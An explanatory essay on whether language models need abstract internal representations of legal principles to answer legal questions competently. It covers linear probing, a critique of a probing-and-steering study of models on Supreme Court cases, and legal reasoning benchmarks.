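# Does competent behaviour require a language model to represent principles abstractly?

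## What would it mean for a model to represent a principle?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. Such models now answer legal questions, often well, and a good legal answer is supposed to rest on principles such as equal protection or due process. Researchers can check for a recognisable trace of a principle inside a model, and sometimes they find none. In probing experiments on US Supreme Court cases, the readout for one instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions) did not clearly beat a readout fitted to shuffled labels. Some people conclude that a model can reason competently with principles that it does not represent in any deep or abstract way. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "represent", "principle" and "deep" mean.

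### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. In the paper's example, the prompt is "New Orleans is in". The final token, "in", doesn't indicate Louisiana, so attention has to bring information from "New" and "Orleans" before the model can give "Louisiana" a high probability. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list at the last layer, so all the information that matters for the prediction has to reach that position. This is why researchers often look at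 the last token of a prompt.

A model's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there for one token. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the stream after layer 20 is the initial vector plus the outputs of twenty layers. Information computed early can therefore stay in the stream to the end unless a later layer cancels it. In Llama-2, an open model family from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. An individual number need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

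### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers take texts for which they already know some property, record the model's activations, and choose weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the known values. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and someone had scored four court cases by how strongly equal protection drove the outcome compared with the average case.

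| Case | First activation | Second activation | Equal-protection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |
| B | 1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The weights 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce all four scores. For case A the sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and for case B it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. On a plot of the two activations, these weights form an arrow that points mostly along the first axis. The further a case lies along the arrow, the higher its predicted score. Researchers call an arrow like this one, in thousands of dimensions, a "direction" for a concept.

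Thousands of dimensions bring a difficulty that the toy example hides. With more activations than examples, some set of weights will usually fit any scores exactly, random ones included. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, write the probe as

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

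Here $A$ has one row of activations per example, $Y$ holds the known values, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the toy example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the weights 0.3 and 0.1, while $\lambda = 4$ halves them to 0.15 and 0.05, which moves every prediction halfway to the average. Researchers pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training examples. They fit the probe on some examples, test it on the others, and keep the value of $\lambda$ that predicts best. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) still uses this method, trying at least twenty values of $\lambda$ for each probe.

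What counts is the score on examples that played no part in the fitting. For a graded property the usual measure is held-out R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. Take two new cases with true scores of +0.5 and −0.5. If their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the unpenalised toy probe predicts +0.3 and −0.3, and R² is 1 − 0.08/0.50 = 0.84. If their activations are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the predictions are −0.1 and +0.1 and R² is −0.44, which is worse than guessing the average both times. For a yes-or-no property researchers often report AUC instead, the share of pairs in which the readout ranks a positive example above a negative one; 0.5 is chance. A property that a linear probe predicts on held-out examples is linearly decodable.

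Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2 and probed the residual stream at the last token of each name. In the largest model, a linear probe recovered latitude and longitude with a held-out R² of 0.911 for places around the world, but only 0.359 for places within New York City. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the worldwide figure only slightly, to 0.926.

### Principles and rules

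The standard account of a legal principle comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967), which attacks H. L. A. Hart's picture of law as a system of rules. On Dworkin's account, a rule applies all or nothing. If a will needs three witnesses, a will with two is invalid, and no other considerations are weighed. A principle counts in favour of an outcome without dictating it, and can have more or less weight than the considerations against that outcome.

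His best-known case is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. A grandson had murdered his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statutes on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused it to him on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. In other settings the same principle is outweighed, and lawyers do not infer that it has been repealed. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can acquire a legal right to go on crossing it.

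Legal philosophers have disputed this distinction ever since. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected the framework of rules and principles within a year, and Hart later denied that he had used "rule" only for all-or-nothing standards. Berman (2021), in *The Challenge of Non-Lexical Determination*, argues that Hart's model can accommodate principles but cannot explain how they operate. The study of language models requires only that some legal considerations come in degrees and can be outweighed, which Hart's reply allows.

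Because a principle has weight, it is natural for a probe to predict a degree, so the experiments use regression and R². A principle can also bear on a case and still lose, so the verdict alone is poor evidence of whether the model weighed it. A model that denies the grandson his inheritance may have weighed the principle, but it may instead have seen this famous case in training or learned a loose association between murderers and losing in court.

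### Three meanings of "deep"

People who call a representation deep may mean that it appears in late layers, that it is independent of surface cues, or that it causes the answer. A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that happens to accompany the principle, such as the word "segregated" or the length of the passage. A representation can easily have one of these three properties without the others. Because the residual stream accumulates information across layers, a late layer can still contain a simple keyword signal from an early one. A keyword signal can also cause the answer while being shallow in the other two senses. An abstract property can appear well before the last layers. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for space and time, for example, rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

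A representation is "late" if it occurs towards the end of the model's stack of layers, "abstract" if it tracks the principle across changes of wording, facts and setting, and "used" if the model's answer depends on it. The dispute about whether competence needs deep representations is mainly about whether they must be abstract and, in its strongest form, whether they must also be used. Lateness is at most weak evidence that a representation is abstract or used.

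Neuroscientists have a test for abstraction that applies directly to language models. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* treats a variable as being in an abstract format when a linear decoder for it generalises to conditions absent from its training. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test because every condition supplies examples for both fitting and testing. A legal version would fit an equal-protection probe on cases about schools and employment, then test it on cases about voting.

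### Four versions of the necessity claim

The necessity claim is that behavioural competence, meaning reliably correct answers across a range of cases including unfamiliar ones, requires a representation of the relevant principle. It has at least four versions, each of which includes the one before. A competent model must have:

- (a) Information: some internal state that differs when the principle applies.
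- (b) Linear decodability: a difference of that kind which a linear probe can read.
- (c) Transfer: a linear readout that goes on working under new wording and new facts.
- (d) Use: answers that depend on the state which the readout picks out.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw up a similar list in *Use and usability* for neuroscience, computer science and philosophy together. They distinguish states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system uses.

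Version (a) requires very little. A model computes its output from its activations, so if its answers change reliably with the principle, its activations must change too. Baker and colleagues note that at this level any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of it. Hardly anyone who denies the necessity claim can be denying it in this sense.

Requiring information to be linearly decodable is stricter than requiring it to be present. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but in a form that a linear decoder cannot extract until the visual system has processed the signals further. A language model's activations might likewise contain a principle in a form that a linear decoder cannot extract.

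Probes with good held-out scores fail to transfer more often than one might expect. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss probes that Azaria and Mitchell fitted in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40 to 60% accurate on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", where guessing would get 50%. Probes can also do worse on new facts. Gurnee and Tegmark observe that a latitude probe could do well even if the model stored only which country a place is in, since the fitting could attach the right latitude to each country. They therefore tested probes on whole countries left out of the fitting. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries roughly right relative to others but wrong in absolute terms. Transfer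 was therefore partial, and it is likely to be a matter of degree for principles too.

A probe only shows that information is available. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can either add a direction to the activations (steering) or replace them with activations from another run (patching).

The list omits the case where an answer depends on a state that tracks the principle in a nonlinear format, which would satisfy (a) but violate (b), (c) and (d) as worded here. Baker and colleagues warn that their own levels are not necessarily nested, for much the same reason. Refuting all three stronger versions would therefore still leave open the possibility that competence requires some internal state that tracks the principle and causally affects the model's answers.

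"Requires" also needs a limit, because the claim is worth arguing about only for trained models of feasible size that face cases they have not encountered before. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with its output, can realise any finite function that a system might compute using representations. A large enough table of legal questions and answers would therefore be competent, so versions (b) to (d) would be false if they were claims about logical possibility. But a table returns only what someone has put into it. Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

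The answer also depends on how competence is defined. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) defines a model's competence by its internal causes. For example, a model is competent at making verbs agree with their subjects to the extent that its representation of the subject's number, rather than of some irrelevant property, determines its choice between "crosses" and "cross". This is sensible to measure, but using it as the definition of competence would make something like version (d) true by stipulation, and no experiment could count against it. Defining competence by the model's outputs alone leaves the question open.

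### The argument against necessity

With the terms fixed, the argument is short:

1. This model answers questions that turn on a given principle reliably well, including unfamiliar ones.
2. This model has no abstract, linearly decodable representation of that principle.
3. Therefore behavioural competence does not require such a representation.

The argument is valid because the necessity claim is universal, so a single competent model without the representation would refute it, however many others have it. Those others would lend the claim some inductive support but could not prove it. A model that has the representation but reasons badly bears on whether the representation is sufficient, not whether it is necessary.

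Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on its premises, and premise 2 has to match the version being criticised. A critic could refute (d) by showing that the answers do not depend on any transferable linear readout. Refuting (b) requires showing that no linear readout exists at any layer or token, which one failed probe cannot establish. The strongest version is thus the easiest to refute, but refuting it does not refute the weaker ones.

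Testing Premise 1 requires cases where the principle affects the right answer. Otherwise, a model could score well without using the principle.

Both premises must also hold of the same model on the same cases. Evidence of competence often comes from large commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, while probing results often come from much smaller open models. A strong exam score from a commercial model and a failed probe on a smaller one are not a counterexample. Timing can cause a similar mismatch within a single model. If the model reaches its verdict after writing several paragraphs of analysis, and the probe reads only the activations before the first word of that analysis, the principle may have become decodable while the model was writing.

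## What did probing models on Supreme Court cases find?

A model that answers well without representing the relevant principles abstractly would show that competent behaviour does not require such representation. The usual candidate comes from a single study that has not been peer reviewed. Its author posted it in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety. The author wanted to know how post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, changes the way open models represent abstract social norms, and whether the answer could help people oversee models.

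The author concluded that most of the instruction-tuned models represent constitutional principles relatively deeply. The argument that competent behaviour does not require abstract representation of principles therefore depends on the study's exception, Qwen 2.5 32B.

### Cases, scores and prompts

The data were 49 landmark opinions from CourtListener, a public database of US court decisions, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, *Roe v. Wade* and *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, helped choose them. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each majority opinion and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each of five principles drove the decision: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism (the division of power between the national government and the states), and privacy or liberty. Claude Sonnet, another Anthropic model, reviewed the scores, and the author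 spot-checked some by hand.

The probes can only be as good as these scores, which measure what drove the majority's decision and so can miss principles that were relevant but lost. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), for instance, equal protection was plainly relevant, but the Court upheld segregated railway carriages. A model whose activations represented the principle in such a case would appear mistaken when measured with a probe trained on these scores.

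Another limitation is that a language model produced the scores and a related model checked them. A successful probe therefore shows that one language model's activations line up with another's judgments. Human lawyers might have scored the cases differently, and the author reports no measure of how far lawyers would agree.

The author gave each model a prompt containing the facts of a case, the legal question, a list of the five principles, and finally a question about how the court should rule and which principles should guide it. The models came from several families, and most were paired, with a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They included Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Google's Gemma 2 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). The author recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing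 its opinion, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer to predict the five scores.

The R² values came from cross-validation with a fifth of the cases held out each time, so each fit used about 39 cases, far fewer than the several thousand activations in each layer.

### What beating shuffled labels means

With only 49 cases, an R² value on its own is hard to trust, so the author added a permutation test. The test randomly reassigns each case's five scores, as a set, to another case and refits the probe. Repeating this many times gives the range of R² values that occur when the activations have no real connection to the scores.

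In every family except Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe for the instruction-tuned model beat the shuffled versions more than 99% of the time. The result for Qwen 2.5 32B was indistinguishable from noise. Base models mostly failed the same test. Size made no clear difference. The two largest gains from base to tuned version were in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, and Gemma 2 27B.

This is decent evidence that the principle scores are linearly decodable from most of the tuned models, as version (b) of the necessity claim requires. But it is weaker evidence than "over 99%" suggests, because that figure measures confidence that some connection exists, not how strong the connection is. A probe fitted to shuffled scores learns noise, so it tends to predict new cases worse than guessing the average would, which makes its R² negative. A real probe can therefore beat nearly all the shuffled ones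 with an R² only a little above zero. The comparison is fair only if each shuffled fit has the same freedom to choose a layer and a penalty as the real one.

More importantly, the probe may be picking up the topic of the dispute rather than the principle. Free-expression cases tend to involve newspapers, leaflets and protests, and federalism cases tend to involve a state and the national government. A probe that picked up only the topic would predict the scores fairly well and easily beat shuffled labels. Fitting the same kind of probe to word counts from the case facts, without a language model, would show how much the topic explains. The author reports no such comparison. The author also did not fit probes on some kinds of dispute and test them on others, which would be the natural check for version (c), transfer.

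The fame of the cases makes this worse. *Brown* appears many times in training data drawn from much of the internet, usually near the words "equal protection", and the model can probably recognise the case from its facts. The probe may then be detecting what the model recalls about a well-known case rather than the result of weighing the facts. Cross-validation doesn't rule this out. It excludes *Brown* when fitting the probe, but the other cases are famous too, and "a case known for equal protection" could be decodable across all of them. Testing the probe on invented cases, or on famous ones with a decisive fact changed, would separate recall from analysis.

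All 49 prompts name the same five principles. Because the list is identical each time, it can't by itself make the activations for one case differ from those for another, but it does give the model the headings to sort the facts under. The probes therefore show at most that the principles are decodable when a prompt has just mentioned them, and a lawyer hearing a client's story gets no such list.

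### Did instruction tuning create the representations?

The author thinks post-training helps put the principles into the activations, since the tuned models passed the test and the base models generally did not. The exceptions are again in the Qwen family. The author reports that the base Qwen models showed more structure linked to the principles than other base models did, and that the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored higher than the tuned one. But the author also reports that base models in all the families failed to beat shuffled labels consistently. The evidence that base Qwen models represent the principles is therefore suggestive at best.

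The general contrast between tuned and base models also needs a direct test of the difference between them, because a tuned model that passes a threshold may differ very little from a base model that narrowly misses it.

The gap could also arise because the two kinds of model are about to write different things. At the end of this prompt, an instruction-tuned model is about to write a legal opinion, so the information that will shape the opinion is probably present at the last token. A base model is only about to continue the text, which could go on in many ways. When the author let the base models write, most of them produced incoherent output, including the kind of advertising copy written to attract search engines. A base model could therefore hold a good deal of information about equal protection at the tokens that describe the facts but little at the last token, because that information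 wasn't relevant to what it was about to write.

Other research on post-training makes this explanation more plausible. Du et al. (2025) compared base and post-trained models from several families and found that post-training left factual knowledge stored in the same places and adapted representations the base models already had. Factual knowledge differs from legal principles, but the result is a reason not to assume that a base model lacks a representation just because a probe detects it only weakly.

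Few researchers have looked inside language models for legal content. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026) examines legal factors. In an earlier study, *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, Ho (2024) compared attention in three models with the same architecture. Mistral 7B is a general-purpose model. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B after further training on 30 billion tokens, mostly legislation and case law from the US, the EU and the UK. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is SaulLM-7B-Base after instruction tuning, partly on synthetic legal tasks.

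Ho took seven short passages, most of them from Indian statutes, and marked the words in each that express a legal concept, such as "notice of retrenchment" in a provision on dismissing workers. Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each head, Ho calculated the share of its attention that went to the marked words and how that share changed with legal training.

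The changes were small for four of the seven concepts, with the average shift in a layer rarely exceeding one percentage point in either direction. The large shifts that legal pre-training did produce mostly moved attention away from the marked words, and instruction tuning then partly reversed this. In the head that Ho examined most closely, legal training adjusted a pattern already present in Mistral 7B. It altered attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the three tokens that make up "retrenchment". Ho concluded that legal training had added no new attention structures matching human legal concepts, and that what the models learned about law did not coincide with those concepts.

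The second conclusion goes further than the measurements allow. A model can represent what a phrase means without attending to every token in it, because earlier layers may already have gathered the meaning at one of those tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark relied on this when they probed only the last token of each place name. In addition, Ho's concepts are stretches of text, but a principle can govern a case whose facts never mention it.

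Ho's results concern different quantities in different models, so they don't contradict the Supreme Court study, even though they seem to suggest the opposite about what tuning adds. Like the work of Du and seven co-authors, they suggest that later training mostly adjusts existing structure. This fits the mundane explanation of the base models' failure better than the idea that instruction tuning creates legal principles from nothing.

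### How deep are the representations?

The author argues that the representations are more than keyword matches because the probes worked better in later layers, attention heads contributed most of the signal, and those heads attended mainly to words other than the obvious keywords.

The first two reasons lose most of their force because the probe read activations at the last token. If every prompt ended with the same question, as the author's description implies, that token and its initial vector were always the same, so the activations there initially contained nothing about the particular case. Any information that distinguished *Roe* from *Brown* had to reach the last token from earlier tokens through attention. This is true even of a crude count of the word "speech". We should therefore expect the signal to be absent in early layers and present in later ones, and attention to play a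 large role, whether the probe detects surface features or abstract principles.

The second reason rests on a more detailed analysis of Gemma 2 27B. Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's prediction splits exactly into one part for each component of the model. If $a$ is the stream for one case, $c_k$ is the output of component $k$ and $w$ holds the probe's weights, then

$$w \cdot a = \sum_k w \cdot c_k$$

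apart from a constant. The author calculated $w \cdot c_k$ for each component in each case and checked how closely it followed the scores from Claude. Attention supplied eight of the ten most influential components. The attention output at layer 22 was among the strongest, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.882 across the five principles. Many heads contributed to this, and no small group of specialists dominated.

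The correlation of 0.882 is high, but it appears to come from the same cases used to fit the probe, unlike the cross-validated R² values. The author describes fitting the probe, taking its weights as directions for the principles, and then correlating the components with the annotated scores, but doesn't mention using a separate set of cases for the last step.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could inflate the figure. Suppose the activations were pure noise with $p$ independent dimensions, and one component supplied a fraction $f$ of their variance. An unpenalised probe with more dimensions than cases fits any scores exactly. The component's part of the prediction then consists of $f$ times the score plus some noise of its own, and its correlation with the scores over $n$ cases comes to about

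$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{n(1-f)}{pf}}}$$

Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 activations per token at each layer. With 49 cases and a component that accounts for a tenth of the variance, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.95, even though the scores are random. Real activations are far from independent, which lowers the correlation. If they varied along only 500 independent dimensions, it would be about 0.7. The observed 0.882 lies between the two, so without further checks it is not evidence that layer 22 does anything with legal principles.

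A simple check would be to fit the directions on 39 cases and correlate the components with the scores of the other ten, or to repeat the whole analysis with shuffled scores and see how often a component reaches 0.88.

Layer 22 is also only about halfway through Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. The author found that removing the contributions of early layers had almost no effect on the correlations, and took this as further evidence that later layers are important. But if the author removed those contributions by subtracting early layers' outputs from the final sum, anything later layers had computed from those outputs would remain. For example, if an early layer detected a keyword and a middle layer copied that signal to the last token, the copy would still be there.

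To examine what the heads attended to, the author drew up keyword lists for the principles. The list for free expression included "speech", "press", "censor" and "petition". The heads most correlated with the principles gave little attention to the listed keywords, somewhat more to general legal vocabulary, and most to the rest of the text.

But most words in a case description fall under "everything else", so we would need to know whether keywords got less attention than their share of the text. Attention is also hard to interpret this way because, by the middle of the model, the vector at a comma may contain information about the whole preceding clause, including its keywords, and a head that attends to the comma can pick that up.

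Attention may be a poor guide to what matters for an answer. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz studied models reasoning about invented criminal cases in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day student project that is also unreviewed. They measured a sentence's importance by replacing it with an alternative and letting the model continue, to see whether the verdict changed. Importance correlated only weakly (0.23) with the attention a sentence received. The test was small and looked at whole sentences, so the true figure could well be different, but the result gives little support to inferring depth from a list of attended words.

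The Supreme Court study leaves open whether the model represents principles abstractly. The representations it found may be deep in the sense the necessity claim requires, but every result the author offers as support would also appear if the probes were only detecting topics or famous cases the model partly remembered.

### Changing the activations

Testing version (d) of the necessity claim, that the answers depend on the state the probe reads, requires interventions. The author tried two and deserves some credit for reporting their untidy results.

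The first was patching, in which the author ran a base model on a prompt, replaced its activations with those from the tuned version at the layers most correlated with the principles, and let the patched model write an opinion. In Gemma 2 27B, the patched base model named the expected principles much as the tuned model did. Most other patched models named none of them in any of the twelve test cases and kept producing incoherent text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the patched base model named expected principles in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 7 for the tuned model.

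Patching is unlikely to have made the base Qwen model better at naming principles than the model the activations came from. A gap of three cases in twelve could easily be chance, and the base model may have been able to name principles without patching.

The success in Gemma is also hard to interpret. Replacing a whole layer transfers everything the tuned model had computed there, including whatever makes it likely to answer the question instead of rambling. Once the base model starts to answer, it will probably mention some of the five principles because they are listed in its prompt. To show that the principle mattered, the author would have had to transfer only the component of the activations along the probe's direction, or patch in activations from a different case and see whether the named principles changed to match the new case.

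The second intervention, steering, comes closer to this, because it changes the activations only along the direction for one principle. The author applied it to Gemma 2 27B. Early attempts with fixed multiples of the direction did very little, so the author scaled the change to the size of the activations themselves:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a token, $\hat{v}$ is the principle's direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which the author applied at every token. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, the model produced gibberish in several languages or repeated a single character. At 0.1 it still wrote readable opinions.

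In 11 of 25 cases, steering towards a principle at this strength made it appear where it had been absent. In 4 others it became less prominent, so the model must already have mentioned it in those cases. Steering away from a principle worked less well. The principle disappeared in 5 cases and became more prominent in 7.

The promotion results are the better half of this evidence, and 11 against 4 is in the right direction, but some of the successes were weak. When the model was steered towards free expression on *Roe v. Wade*, it put the principle in fifth place out of five and remarked that it wasn't directly relevant. The principle also appeared when the model was steered away from it. The results for *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 case on restricting entry from several mostly Muslim countries, were closer to what one would hope for. Privacy and liberty were in fifth place without steering,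 dropped out when the model was steered away from them, and got a firmer endorsement when it was steered towards them.

Suppressing the direction strengthened the principle more often than it removed it, the opposite of what we would expect if the direction controlled the principle. This looks more like the effect of disturbing the model and reshuffling the bottom of its list of principles. The obvious control is a random direction of the same length. If random directions also made absent principles appear in about 11 of 25 cases, the steering results would not be evidence about legal principles in particular. The author reports no such control, so the study offers only weak support for version (d), even in the model where the interventions worked best.

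### The exception that the argument needs

In this study, only the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B can be used to argue that competent behaviour does not require a model to represent principles abstractly. The base models that failed the probing test do not support this argument, because most of them could not produce a coherent legal opinion. The tuned models in the other families passed the test.

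The probe found no clear signal in Qwen 2.5 32B, although the same method found one in the other tuned models on the same 49 cases. Any signal at the last token of Qwen 2.5 32B is therefore probably weaker or in some other form. But the author rightly says only that there was not enough evidence to rule out noise. A sample of 49 can easily miss a real but modest signal, so the result is not evidence that the principles are absent.

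The choice of probe also affects the result. JeaniceK and colleagues tried several kinds on a model of 8 billion parameters, to predict whether it was leaning towards guilty or innocent as it reasoned. On new cases, a linear probe on averaged activations was right 72% of the time, while a probe that could attend to different tokens was right 95% of the time. These probes predicted a verdict rather than a principle, but they show how much information a simple linear probe can miss in a legal task.

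Premise 1 of the argument has less support than premise 2. The author reports no score for how well Qwen 2.5 32B answered the legal questions. The only behavioural results in the discussion concern whether models named the target principles, as in the counts for Qwen 2.5 7B, and a model can name a principle by copying it from the prompt. We therefore don't know whether Qwen 2.5 32B reached defensible rulings on these cases, or did so for defensible reasons. Anyone who cites the study as a case of competence without representation needs other evidence of competence, such as the model's benchmark results, but those cover different questions from the ones on which the probe failed.

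Competence in constitutional law also can't be taken for granted in models of this kind. The study used model families from 2024, and its models were small even then compared with the leading commercial ones. Gubelmann and Hongler's much more recent *Too Fast, Too Shallow* tested 19 language models, some of them built for extended reasoning, on three constitutional questions from three legal systems. It found that logically irrelevant features of the material heavily influenced the models' judgments.

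## How well do language models reason about law?

The Supreme Court probing study did not measure how well Qwen 2.5 32B reasons about law, so the evidence for premise 1, that the model is competent, has to come from other researchers' legal tests. Most of these researchers designed their tests for other purposes, and a model can score well on them by remembering the law or guessing the usual outcome.

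### What legal tests measure

The usual starting point is *LegalBench* (2023), which sorts 162 tasks into six types of legal reasoning. Issue-spotting is noticing that some facts raise a legal question, and rule-recall is knowing which rule governs it. Rule-application is working out how the rule applies to the facts, and rule-conclusion is stating the result. Interpretation concerns the meaning of legal texts, and rhetorical understanding concerns how legal arguments work.

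One of its illustrations uses *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, in which the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. A lawyer who has to locate a company for federal jurisdiction recalls this rule and looks for facts about where the officers work. This is a rule in Dworkin's sense, not a principle, so a model could do well on many such tasks without handling principles.

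More recent tests show that models are better at predicting the outcome of a case than at identifying its legal basis. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ChJGBench, a set of 3,462 real Chinese cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.975 at predicting the criminal charge but only 0.422 at identifying the statutory provisions that applied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models, scored 0.971 and 0.644. Predicting a charge may require little legal knowledge, because the facts of a crime such as theft usually make the charge obvious.

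Hu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2.73 million examples, mostly from judicial documents. Its average score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, higher than that of every larger model in the comparison. The score for statutory provisions more than doubled, while the score for charges hardly changed. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning which provisions Chinese courts apply, which is closer to recall than to reasoning.

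Leading models now also pass bar exams. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models met the admission threshold for the Taiwanese bar, though other language models marked the written answers. Nearly all the models did best on its multiple-choice questions about constitutional law and worse on those about administrative law, which has many obscure and frequently amended statutes. Greater skill with constitutional principles would explain this pattern, but so would the much larger amount of writing about constitutional law in the training data.

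### A famous case with a changed fact

To tell a memorised answer from a grasp of the principle, researchers need cases where the two lead to different results. *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a grandson murdered his grandfather, can supply one. A model that has memorised the holding, that a murderer cannot inherit under his victim's will, will answer correctly whenever someone describes those facts.

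Suppose instead that the grandfather and grandson jointly owned a house, half each, on terms that gave the survivor the whole. The grandson again commits the murder. The stored holding concerns wills, so it does not cover the house. A loose association between murderers and losing in court suggests that he should forfeit all of it. Under the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong, he cannot take his grandfather's half, which he would gain through the murder, but he keeps his own half because he already owned it. Statutes in many US states reach this result.

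Those statutes are a problem for the test because a model may have memorised them too. A better test would apply the principle in a setting that no statute covers. For example, a market might give its best pitch to the trader with the longest unbroken attendance. One trader locks a rival's van in a garage, so the rival misses a day and loses the lead. The principle counts against giving the saboteur the pitch. But if the saboteur already had the longer record, he gained nothing by the sabotage, and the principle gives no reason to deny him the pitch, though the market might still want to punish him. A model that gets most such pairs of cases right, across many settings, is competent in the sense required for the argument.

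Some experiments come close to this design. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a rule against wearing shoes in a flat, introduced to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand new shoes breaks the text of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. Earlier work found that models' judgments on cases like this correlated very highly with people's, but the cases had been on the open web before the models' training ended, so the models could have seen them. The 2025 study presents its results as evidence that models have mastered the concept of a rule. This is some of the better evidence for premise 1, since interpreting a rule by its purpose is close to applying a principle. But agreeing with people about household rules is easier than deciding how much weight equal protection should have against a state's other interests.

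### Common, rare and invented rules

American states often answer the same legal question differently, so their laws can be used to test whether a language model reasons or recalls. Doyle and Tucker did this in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They gave models a legal rule and a set of facts, and varied the rule between one used by most states, one used by a small minority, and an invented one that no state has adopted. The rules concerned damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements (contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor). For each area, they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for which changing the rule changed the correct answer.

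The models did best on majority rules, less well on invented rules and worst on minority rules. A model that applied the rule it was given should do about equally well on all three. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance may depend on similarity to the training data rather than on a general ability to reason about law.

That conclusion is plausible, but familiarity alone doesn't explain the results. Invented rules are the least familiar, so models should have done worst on them, yet their results were middling. Doyle and Tucker suggest that common rules interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them. For example, a model told that all noncompete agreements are void might still consider whether a particular one is reasonable, as courts in most states would. But invented rules can contradict common ones too. Perhaps the invented rules were easier to apply, or differed so much from the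 real ones that the models were less likely to confuse them. Whatever the explanation, the results suggest that the models can apply some rules they have not memorised, though not reliably.

Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI products, found that legal research tools scored on average 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction than on other questions, although ChatGPT did equally well on both. Questions about several jurisdictions also require more searching, so confusing one jurisdiction's rules with another's may explain only part of the drop.

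### Bar questions with more and more help

In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their correct answers when given more information. They took 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam, each with an explanation written by law professors, and divided the explanations into stages. A model first answered with no help. It then answered again after each stage was added: a summary of the facts, the legal issue, the name of the relevant law, the content of the rule, its application to the facts and finally the conclusion.

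Under their measure, Stable Accuracy, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly at all seven levels. Guessing among four options gets a quarter of questions right on an ordinary test, but gets all seven versions of a question right only about once in 16,000 tries. For mid-sized models, Stable Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting answered about 95% of questions correctly without help, and rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one when given more help.

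Calais and colleagues take the drop to mean that ordinary accuracy overstates legal ability. But random errors alone would cause part of it. A model that is right 90% of the time on every version, with independent errors, would be right on all seven only 48% of the time. To reduce random errors, the researchers took a majority vote over three runs, and models still got some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. This is reasonable evidence that smaller models are fragile, but we can't tell from it whether they were missing principles or were just easily distracted by longer prompts.

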